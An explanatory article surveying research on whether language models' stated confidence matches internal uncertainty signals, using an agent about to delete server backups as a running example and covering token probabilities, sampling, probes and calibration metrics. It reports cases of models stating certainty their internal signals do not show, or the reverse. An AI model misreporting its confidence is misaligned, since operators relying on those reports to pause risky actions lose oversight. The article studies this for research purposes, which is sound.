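# Whether an AI Model's Stated Doubt Matches Its Internal Uncertainty

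## What stated doubt and internal uncertainty are, and how their match is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so the text it produces can run commands, send messages or change files. Suppose an agent is freeing space on a company's server and has just written a command to delete a folder of old backups, which might hold the only copy of something. If an operator knew how uncertain the agent was about the folder's contents, they could make it stop and ask first. The easiest way to find out is to ask the agent for a confidence level or look for hesitation in the reasoning it wrote before the command. Since about 2022, researchers have studied whether a model's stated doubt reveals its uncertainty by comparing that doubt with other estimates of the uncertainty, mostly on short factual questions whose answers are easy to check.

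### What there is to compare

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(T_i) = \frac{e^{L_i}}{\sum_j e^{L_j}}$$

where $L_i$ is the logit of token $T_i$. The software then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If a multiple-choice question ends with "Answer:" and the model gives the token "B" a probability of 0.69, then 0.69 is one measure of its confidence in B, its token-probability confidence.

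As the network turns text into probabilities, each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on hidden states, can often predict whether an answer will be right. Researchers can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. These methods all estimate the model's internal uncertainty, but they don't directly show what it "believes". The estimates can also disagree. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three estimators applied to the same reasoning gave different results for how well a model's words matched its internal state.

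Stated doubt consists only of text. A stated confidence is the number or phrase that a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. Expressed hesitation is doubt that the model writes without being asked, often in the reasoning trace, the working that many recent models write out before their final answer. A model produces a stated "90%" in the same way as everything else it writes, a token or two at a time, and nothing in that procedure ties the number to the probability that the model gave to the answer itself.

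### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, its internal estimate with its accuracy, or its stated confidence with its internal estimate. Only the last comparison tests whether the model's words match its internal state. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, use "calibration" only for comparisons with correctness. This is useful because a model can pass one test and fail another.

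Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.6 for each of a hundred answers, its internal confidence is also 0.6, and only 40 of the answers are right. The stated confidence matches the internal confidence, but both are too high. Now suppose the model states 0.9, its internal confidence is 0.6, and 90 answers are right. The stated confidence is perfectly calibrated and a user could rely on it, but it does not report the internal confidence, which is much too low. The case that matters most for supervision is when the model states 0.9, its internal confidence is 0.6, and 60 answers are right, because the internal confidence is calibrated but the user sees only a stated figure that is too high. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern of this kind, in which the hidden states contain well-calibrated information about accuracy but stated confidence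 is encoded along a nearly unrelated direction.

Two thought experiments show that a model can be well calibrated even if its stated doubt does not match its internal uncertainty. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, pointed out that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without sharing that person's beliefs. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, imagined a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy channels and is internally sure of them. To be calibrated, it would have to hedge claims it does not internally doubt, and so misreport its own state.

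Accuracy is ultimately what matters to an operator deciding whether to allow a deletion. A match between a model's stated doubt and its internal uncertainty is valuable to the extent that the internal uncertainty carries information about errors, because the stated doubt then passes that information on. The match also has the practical advantage that it can hold or fail for a single answer, whereas calibration is a property of groups of answers, since each answer is either right or wrong and never 60% right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) emphasize this difference in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, and it matters for a rule that pauses an agent, which has to decide one step at a time.

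### Calibration and ranking, on ten answers

A confidence signal is calibrated if, for every value $p$, the answers that receive confidence $p$ are right a fraction $p$ of the time. With finite data nobody can check every value separately, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used as its main measure:

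$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $n$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is the bin's average confidence. A lower value means a better match.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states a confidence of 0.95 on five of them and gets four right, then states 0.85 on the other five and gets one right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and 0.65 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.40. The stated numbers are poor as probabilities, because the model's average confidence is 90% and it is right half the time.

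Yet the numbers do separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 16 of them, equal confidence in 8 and lower confidence in 1, so the AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

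| Confidence on the five answers with four right | Confidence on the five answers with one right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The second row changes the numbers but keeps their order, so the calibration error falls to zero and the AUROC stays the same. The third row is also perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. An operator who used the first signal and paused the agent whenever its confidence fell below 0.7 would never pause it. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would stop four of the five errors, with one needless stop. A signal that ranks answers well but is badly calibrated can therefore still be useful if the operator has some record of past outcomes for setting the threshold.

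The same ten answers show that the match between words and internal state also needs more than one measure. If the model's internal confidences were 0.80 and 0.20, and its stated confidences were 0.95 and 0.85, stated and internal confidence would correlate perfectly but differ by 0.40 on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore report correlation and distance separately.

A signal can rank predictions well and still be poorly calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the probabilities that a small forecasting model stated for its own predictions. The two ranked the predictions almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities. But the stated probabilities were less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. Predictions with a stated probability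 of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those with a stated probability of 0.75 came true 44% of the time.

A model with an AUROC in the 0.70s may have to withhold many correct answers to avoid most of its errors. Yona, Geva and Matias found values between 0.70 and 0.85 across the literature on realistic factual questions. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 and above. The exact figures are specific to their simulation, but an agent that stopped at half of its correct steps would be of little use.

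### How the question took shape, 2022 to 2024

Early work mostly tested whether models hold usable information about their own correctness. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, studied models of up to 52 billion parameters. One method showed a model an answer it had produced and measured the probability it gave to the token "True", called P(True). Another trained an added output to predict, before the model produced an answer, whether it would get the question right. This prediction was called P(IK), for "I know". The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, though replacing one option with "none of the above" made their calibration noticeably worse. P(IK) generalized only partly to new kinds of task, where it was often poorly calibrated. The paper also raises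 the concern that such a predictor may learn how hard a question is in general, rather than whether this particular model can answer it. However, models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than that of another model of similar ability, which is evidence of at least some self-knowledge.

In the same year, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with a stated confidence such as "61%" or "medium". The training label was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem. This was a crude choice, since it could attach low confidence to 10 × 10 = 100 because the model usually failed at two-digit multiplication. After training on addition and subtraction, the model's stated confidence had a lower mean squared error than the probability of its answer on questions with several correct answers (22.0 against 37.4,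 on a percentage scale). On multiplication and division, stated confidence had the higher error (15.5 against 10.4). Lin and colleagues argued for putting confidence in words because a token probability measures how likely a particular string is. If a true claim can be phrased in many ways, the model may give each phrasing a low probability, whereas a person who calls a vaccine likely to work is describing the vaccine's chance of working.

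By 2023 most people were using chat models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human raters prefer and can distort a model's probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that asking these models to state their confidence as a number often gave better-calibrated confidence than estimating their answer probabilities from ten samples. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.140 to 0.068, and to 0.050 when the model first had to name two candidate answers. On questions built around common misconceptions, it fell only from 0.451 to 0.389.

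Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. The five models they tested mostly gave confidences between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, and these were well above the models' accuracy. Better prompts could reduce the calibration error considerably, but it remained hard to tell right answers from wrong ones. Methods with access to the model's internals did only a little better, with AUROCs of 0.605 against 0.522 in one comparison, neither far from the 0.5 expected from guessing. Such studies may disagree partly because they measure differently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) showed that the choice of protocol can change which signal looks better, even when the answers are identical.

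All of these studies took accuracy as the yardstick. In 2024 two groups compared words with internal estimates directly. Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, correlated the token probability of a multiple-choice answer with the model's reply when asked how certain it was, on a six-step scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain". Yona, Aharoni and Geva dealt with ordinary prose, where nobody has asked for a rating. They scored each claim for decisiveness, meaning the probability that a reader would give it judging by the wording alone, and for confidence, meaning the share of 20 further sampled answers that did not contradict it. The faithfulness of a response $R$ with $n$ claims is then

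$$F(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

If 8 of the 20 samples contradict a claim, the model's confidence in it is 0.6. A flat assertion of the claim has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness is 0.6. A model that always sounds certain therefore has a faithfulness equal to its confidence on every answer. The average is 0.5 when all confidence levels count equally, so 0.5 is the baseline. Later papers, including *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), call this property faithful calibration and use the same formula.

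Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with one short correct answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation across research on uncertainty in language models. An action such as deleting a folder has no reference answer to check it against, and an agent may take dozens of such actions in a row.

### Two directions of mismatch

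Models can be unsure without saying so. With an ordinary prompt, none of the five models that Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested hedged, although repeated sampling showed that they were often unsure. Their faithfulness scores ran from 0.52 to 0.57. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes the same behaviour. A model may change its answer when asked again, but it gives each answer without a qualification, or with one that does not reflect the variation. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4 was asked where one would be concerned about finding a cavity. It chose "teeth" with an internal confidence of 0.69, then said it was very certain, which counts as 1.00.

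A model can also state doubt that has no internal counterpart. When asked where you met your best friend since kindergarten, GPT-4 answered "school" with an internal confidence of 0.99 and a stated certainty of 0.20. The stated certainty may not have been the faulty signal, because a model could not know the answer and the token probability mainly reflects which option it was going to pick. A mismatch shows that the two signals differ, but telling which one to trust requires comparing them with accuracy, where that is possible. Asking models to hedge does not fix the mismatch either. When Yona, Aharoni and Geva told models to convey uncertainty, the models added some hedges, but often to the wrong answers, and the best score for any model was 0.70.

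If the agent on the server doesn't voice its doubt, the deletion goes ahead when an internal signal might have stopped it. If it states doubt that its internal signals don't show, it asks needless questions, and an operator who receives enough of them has good reason to stop reading them. Even when stated and internal confidence match perfectly, the model can be confident and wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias call these errors "honest mistakes" and see no remedy except giving the model more knowledge. If the agent has misidentified the folder in this way, neither its words nor its internal signals will provide a reason to stop the command.

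## Measuring a model's uncertainty from inside

Researchers can measure a model's uncertainty using token probabilities, repeated samples or hidden states. These methods require different access to the model and fail in different ways. Because each gives only an estimate, researchers cannot use one to prove that another is accurate.

### Token probabilities

The simplest case is a question with lettered options. The software records the logits for A, B, C and D at the position where the answer will appear and applies the softmax function to those four alone. If the logits are 3, 2, 1 and 0, A gets a probability of 0.64. Because the calculation ignores the rest of the vocabulary, the four probabilities add up to 1 even if the model was about to write something else, such as a refusal. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, use this method after cutting a model's reasoning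 short and prompting it to answer at once. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, keep the whole vocabulary in the softmax. They show a model a program, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability of "Yes" or "No", whichever is higher.

An answer of many tokens needs some way to combine their probabilities. Multiplying them gives the probability of that exact string, which shrinks with every added token: twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms instead, as *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) does for one of its baselines:

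$$\text{LogProb}(S) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p(y_t)$ is the probability of the token at position $t$. For the twenty tokens, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.9 per token, regardless of length. But averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If nineteen tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the token that names the folder to delete has 0.2, the average still corresponds to 0.91.

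When such numbers are consistently too high or too low, temperature scaling can correct them. It divides every logit by a constant before the softmax, and researchers choose the constant on questions with known answers so that confidence comes close to accuracy. With a constant of 2, the 0.64 above falls to 0.46. The most probable option stays the same, and when there are only two options, so does the order of the questions by confidence. The method can therefore fix calibration, but it does little to help a signal that ranks right and wrong answers poorly.

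Token probabilities also mix doubt about content with doubt about wording, as Lin and colleagues pointed out, and post-training distorts them further. Pretraining rewards a model for giving each token roughly the probability with which it occurs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then raises the probability of responses that raters prefer, without ensuring that answers given a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. This is a likely reason why Tian and colleagues often found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities.

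### Why one answer token says little about a reasoning model

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and by then the trace has usually settled what the answer will be. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $x$ is a sum over every trace $r$ it could have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

The probability of the answer token is only the last factor, for the one trace the model wrote. Suppose that 60% of the agent's possible traces conclude that the folder is safe to delete and 40% conclude the opposite, and that after each trace the model gives 0.99 to the conclusion it reached. The answer token will have a probability of 0.99 every time, although the probability of the answer "safe" across all traces is about 0.6. Nobody can compute the sum over all traces directly, because the number of possible traces grows exponentially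 with their length, as Mao and Venkat (2026) note in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*.

On mathematics questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination, the model Qwen3-8B's confidence in its final answer tokens had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.19. Averaging confidence over the whole response reduced the error to 0.14. *TERMINATOR* (2026) aligned many traces at the point where the final answer first appeared and averaged the token confidence around it. The average spiked at the answer and showed no consistent pattern elsewhere. High confidence at that point is therefore typical of traces, so it is weak evidence about any particular one.

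### DeepConf: scoring the whole trace

DeepConf, a method that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*, takes a reading at every token of the trace. At position $i$ it looks up the $k$ most probable candidates for the next token and computes

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

where $P_i(j)$ is the probability of candidate $j$. The minus sign makes the formula look like a measure of doubt, but a higher value means more confidence. If the model is sure of the next token, the other candidates have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are large negative numbers. With $k = 3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005 give a score of 3.3, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.2.

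The method then averages the scores over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. A trace's score can come from its lowest window, the average of the lowest tenth of its windows, or its last 2,048 tokens. Fu and colleagues used these scores to choose among many traces for the same problem. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a plain majority vote over 512 traces from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was right 97.0% of the time. Keeping only the tenth of the traces with the most confident endings, and weighting their votes by confidence, raised accuracy to 99.9%. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the same filter lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. DeepConf can also work while the model is writing. It sets a threshold from 16 complete traces and stops any later trace whose current window scores below it, which is close to what an operator would want from a pause trigger.

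The DeepConf score has no natural upper limit. To compare it with the confidence a model expresses in words, *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* divided it by 8, a constant chosen from the range of values in preliminary experiments. The paper also used 5 candidates per token, where Fu and colleagues had used 20. The scaled score is still not a probability, so a value of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance.

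It is also uncertain whether the score measures anything beyond the length of a trace. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for each of 500 mathematics problems. Mallappa compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, so that differences in difficulty between problems could not improve the score's results. On the harder set, the lowest-window score had an AUROC of 0.585, while preferring shorter traces had 0.715. On the easier set, the figures were 0.625 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could explain, its AUROC fell to 0.486 on the harder set and 0.520 on the easier one, which is about chance.

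The explanation is partly statistical. Token confidence drifts slowly over a trace, and a longer trace has more chances to drift low, so its minimum tends to fall even if nothing has gone wrong. When Mallappa extended single traces on the harder set from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, confidence in the lowest window fell by 0.74. It fell by only 0.15 when she shuffled the tokens, which keeps the values but removes the drift. Stopping traces early on low confidence didn't help either. With half the full compute, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy on the harder set, against 88.4% for the best stopping rule.

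These results don't refute DeepConf, because they come from one small model, and Fu and colleagues reported their gains on larger models and harder problems. But they matter for agents, whose traces will tend to be longer on harder tasks. A rule that pauses an agent based on its lowest-confidence window could stop it mainly for thinking a long time. Anyone using such a rule should first compare it with one based on length alone.

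### Repeated samples

Sampling avoids the difficulties of wording and of the single trace by looking only at where the model ends up. The software puts the same question to the model several times, with random draws switched on, and then groups the answers by meaning, usually with the help of another language model. The share of answers in the largest group is the agreement. Semantic entropy takes all the groups into account:

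$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the samples in group $c$.

Suppose the agent answers ten times what the old backup folder holds. Six answers describe duplicates of files stored elsewhere, three describe the only copy of a customer database, and one describes temporary logs. The agreement is 0.6, and the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

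The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and 2.30 if no two did. Suppose only three of the six "duplicates" answers use identical words, and only two of the three "database" answers do. Counting every wording as a separate answer, instead of grouping answers by meaning, would then give an entropy of 1.83, about half of it due to phrasing.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) cites earlier work in which semantic entropy detected invented answers better than raw token probabilities did. But if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is 0. The most common answer can also be wrong when the model's answers vary. In Mallappa's data on grade-school problems, the majority answer among 16 traces was wrong on 9% of the problems, although at least one trace was right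 on 98% of them. So on about 7% of the problems, at least one trace reached the right answer but the majority answer was wrong.

The result also depends on the sampling settings. With the randomness turned off, a model gives the same answer every time and appears certain of everything. With ten samples, agreement can only be measured in steps of 0.1.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required, particularly for reasoning models. Fu and colleagues report that generating 511 extra traces per question for AIME 2025 took 100 million additional tokens in one case. Ten samples would take far fewer tokens, but an agent that reasons at length before each of fifty steps would still have to do ten times as much reasoning.

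Some methods compare a model's sampled answers by their hidden states instead of their text. One of them, EigenScore, measures how widely the hidden states at the ends of the answers spread out. Campos and colleagues tested it on programming problems and found no consistent advantage over methods that need only one pass through the model. EigenScore also gives each problem a single score, so it may show that a problem is hard for the model without showing which of the sampled programs is wrong.

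### Hidden states

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. To train the probe, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save a hidden state for each one, and label it by whether the model answered correctly. They then fit $w$ and $b$ to predict the labels, without changing the language model.

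The hidden state can come from a point before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt for 444 programming tasks, which gave 2,560 numbers per task at each layer. On tasks it had not seen, a linear probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so the probe's result could partly reflect length. The study therefore also trained probes on hidden states with the linear effect of length removed.

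*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of features from inside five models on seven sets of questions. A linear probe on plain hidden states was hard to beat when the training and test questions came from the same source, and only 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for most of the benefit. The quality of the labels mattered more than their number. Probes did better when another language model had graded the training answers for meaning than when software had graded them by word overlap with a reference answer.

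The labels also determine what a probe measures, though papers may call the output "confidence". Boppana and colleagues trained theirs to predict which option the model would eventually choose, so a high value means that the model has settled on an answer, right or wrong. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether repeated samples would disagree. Campos and colleagues predicted separately whether a program was correct and whether the model's verdict on it was correct. When a model rightly rejects a bad program, the program is incorrect but the verdict is correct. An operator who used any of these probes to detect doubt in general would be measuring something narrower.

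### Following doubt through a long trace

A linear probe reads the hidden state at one token, but in a long trace the useful information may be at another. When Boppana and colleagues applied linear probes at arbitrary points in the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, the probes predicted the final answer at close to chance. Adding up the hidden states of all tokens also works poorly. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that each new step changes the total less as the trace grows, so a late mistake has little effect on it.

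Attention probes learn which tokens to count. In the simplest form, the probe gives every token a score, converts the scores to weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted average of the hidden states:

$$z = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}$$

where $q$ is a learned vector. A small classifier then reads $z$. Boppana and colleagues trained such probes on traces cut off at random points, so that they would work at any stage of the reasoning, and they succeeded where the linear probes had failed. The gain can be more modest. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), attention probes detected whether reasoning was on a correct path with about 84% accuracy, compared with 78% for linear probes.

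Mao and Venkat's recurrent score needs no trained probe. It divides the trace into steps and gives each step a confidence $q_i$, which is an average of token probabilities restricted to tokens with strong links to the previous step. The links come from comparing the vectors that represent the tokens of the two steps. The score then carries earlier doubt forward:

$$p_i = \delta q_i + (1 - \delta)\,p_{i-1}$$

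with $p_1 = q_1$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The last value is the confidence in the answer. Take four steps with confidences of 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, and $\delta = 0.4$. The score runs 0.90, 0.66, 0.76, 0.81. The final step alone would give 0.90 and hide the doubtful second step.

On the Gaokao questions with Qwen3-8B, the recurrent score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.036, compared with 0.14 for the plain average. On causal reasoning questions with Gemma3-12B, however, its error was 0.110, slightly worse than a rival method's 0.101. Mao and Venkat found that values of $\delta$ between 0.2 and 0.6 usually worked best, since higher values ignore past doubt and lower ones give it too much weight.

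The formula is also limited on long tasks because each later step multiplies an earlier step's weight by $1 - \delta$. At $\delta = 0.4$, a step's weight falls from 0.4 when it occurs to about 0.002 ten steps later. If the agent was unsure at the start whether it had found the right folder, and then wrote ten confident steps about how to delete it, the initial doubt would barely affect the score.

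### How probes fare on new tasks

A company that trains a probe on questions with known answers will want to use it on ungraded work, and the evidence on whether this works is mixed. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly different from the training data. They scored each method by rejecting the most uncertain answers first and tracking how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. A score of 1 means perfect ordering, 0 equals random rejection, and negative scores are worse than random. The table gives their results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The second probe reads attention patterns, or how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. The last column uses the probability of the whole answer, which needs no training, so its score stays the same.

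| Training data | Probe on middle-layer hidden states | Probe on attention patterns (two layers) | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the test questions | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.57 |

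The two probes look identical in the table's first row, which doesn't reveal that one of them later does worse than random rejection. For longer answers, the probes scored at most 0.32 at first and 0.12 or less on any new data, though here the probability of the answer was useless too, at −0.01. Some of the loss comes from the grading method. Under the largest shift, the hidden-state probe in the table kept 66% of its original score when a language model graded the test answers, compared with 51% under the standard automatic measure.

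Stacey and colleagues also found that linear probes still worked well when retrained on the new data. The hidden states still contained information about errors, but its relation to correctness had changed.

Other studies found that probes transfer better to new questions. *DUD* (2026) trained a probe on one set of factual questions, HotpotQA, and tested it on another, TriviaQA. The AUROC was 0.829, less than 2% below that of a probe trained on TriviaQA. Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes on general-knowledge questions and applied them to graduate-level science questions, where further training on 20 examples barely improved them. In both cases the new questions resembled the old ones, since both sets were factual in the first study and multiple choice with four options in the second. That similarity probably explains part of the disagreement between studies, but not all of it,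 because Stacey and colleagues saw large losses even between datasets for the same task. They reviewed earlier work and found no two papers that had tested on the same combination of new datasets.

Simple designs seem to generalize better. In Srey and colleagues' comparison, raw hidden states lost much of their advantage on new datasets, while compact features, such as the probabilities of the top ten tokens, kept more of their performance. Larger, non-linear probes generally did worse on new datasets, perhaps because they had learned peculiarities of the training data.

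A predictor can transfer well to new tasks and still be poor at judging individual answers. Campos and colleagues trained predictors of program correctness on one coding benchmark and found that they transferred fairly well to another. The predictors worked largely by recognizing problems on which the model tends to fail, and were much worse at telling a good program from a bad one for the same problem. Kadavath and colleagues had raised the same concern in 2022. An operator could learn from such a probe that deletions on a server are risky in general, but needs to know whether deleting a particular folder is risky.

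Campos and colleagues also tried to find the part of the hidden state that controls the model's verdict on a program, by copying values from one run into another and checking whether the verdict changed. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe restricted to that part held up best when the programming language changed, with an AUROC 0.09 above that of the verdict's token probability. The benefit was not consistent for gpt-oss-20b, the other model they tested, or when the benchmark changed.

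### Comparing the estimators with one another

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest comparison of confidence estimators for reasoning models. Its benchmark contains 347,496 traces from six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters, on medical, financial, legal, mathematical and general questions. The estimators were trained on 10,000 questions from ten datasets and tested on about 52,000 from six others, so the benchmark also measures how well they transfer to new datasets.

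No method did well. The best AUROC, averaged over models and datasets, was 0.672, from a separate text encoder that read the written trace and had no access to the model's internals. The best method based on hidden states reached 0.659, and one based on token-probability statistics reached 0.639. An earlier probe that reads the trace piece by piece scored 0.598, slightly below the 0.603 for the model's own stated confidence. Stated confidence was the worst calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.279. The lowest ECE was 0.148, for a version of the text encoder that also used the trace's division into steps.

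Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration, but it looks small in their figures, where the best-calibrated method had an AUROC of 0.670, close to the highest. More importantly, elaborate networks that modelled the links between steps did hardly better than simple ones, which suggests that the hidden states, at least as summarized for each chunk of reasoning, contained little more useful information. The benchmark leaves out repeated sampling because it takes so much compute, and it caps responses at 4,096 tokens, which is short for current reasoning models.

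Ghosh and colleagues did include sampling. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of 500 factual or mathematical questions, and registered their hypotheses and pass rules in advance. They compared stated confidence, a linear probe and agreement among ten samples. To separate calibration from the ability to sort answers, they split the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

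$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \bar{y}(1 - \bar{y})$$

$$\text{resolution} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(b) - \bar{y}\bigr)^2$$

Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over the bins. In the resolution, $\bar{y}$ is the overall accuracy, so the term is large when high-confidence and low-confidence answers really do differ in accuracy. On the 842 test questions for which all three signals were available, and after recalibration, the results were:

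| Signal | ECE (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Linear probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest calibration error and sampling the highest, but the order is reversed for resolution and Brier score. The models were right on only 28% of these questions, and the recalibrated stated confidences mostly stayed near that figure, which kept calibration error low but separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Mao and Venkat's recurrent score also calls for caution, because they evaluated it on calibration and likelihood without reporting how well it ranks answers.

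Models' stated confidence was also inconsistent across question formats. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer lost two points. If all three formats measured the same quantity, the results should have correlated strongly, and the researchers had set 0.60 as the minimum. The correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. Models that had stated a confidence of 90 or more still chose to pass 27% of the time.

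The probe results are also open to some doubt. For factual questions, the probes could predict disagreement among samples using layers only about 7% of the way into the network. But in 9 of 11 factual cases, a classifier that only counted the words in the question did as well as the probe at that depth. The early signal may therefore reflect the question's topic more than anything the model has worked out. The study also tested only small models from one family. A planned comparison of a model before and after instruction training failed because the model used only two of the five confidence labels before that training.

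### What each method needs

An operator's access to the model often determines which methods they can use. A company that rents a model over the internet may receive only its text, perhaps with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, while a company that runs an open model on its own machines can record everything the model computes.

| Method | Access to the model | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
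| Stated confidence | Text only | One short reply |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Text only | About ten responses instead of one, plus grouping by meaning |
| Text encoder reading the trace | Text only, plus graded examples for training | One pass through a separate, smaller model |
| Answer-token or mean token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| DeepConf score | Probabilities of the top candidates at every token | Almost none for one trace; 16 or more complete traces to set a threshold for each problem |
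| Recurrent confidence score | Token probabilities and the vectors that represent the tokens | Grows in proportion to the length of the trace |
| Linear probe | Hidden state at one token, plus graded examples | Almost none after training |
| Attention probe | Hidden states at every token, plus labelled traces | Small after training, but storage grows with the trace |

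## How closely stated confidence follows the internal measures

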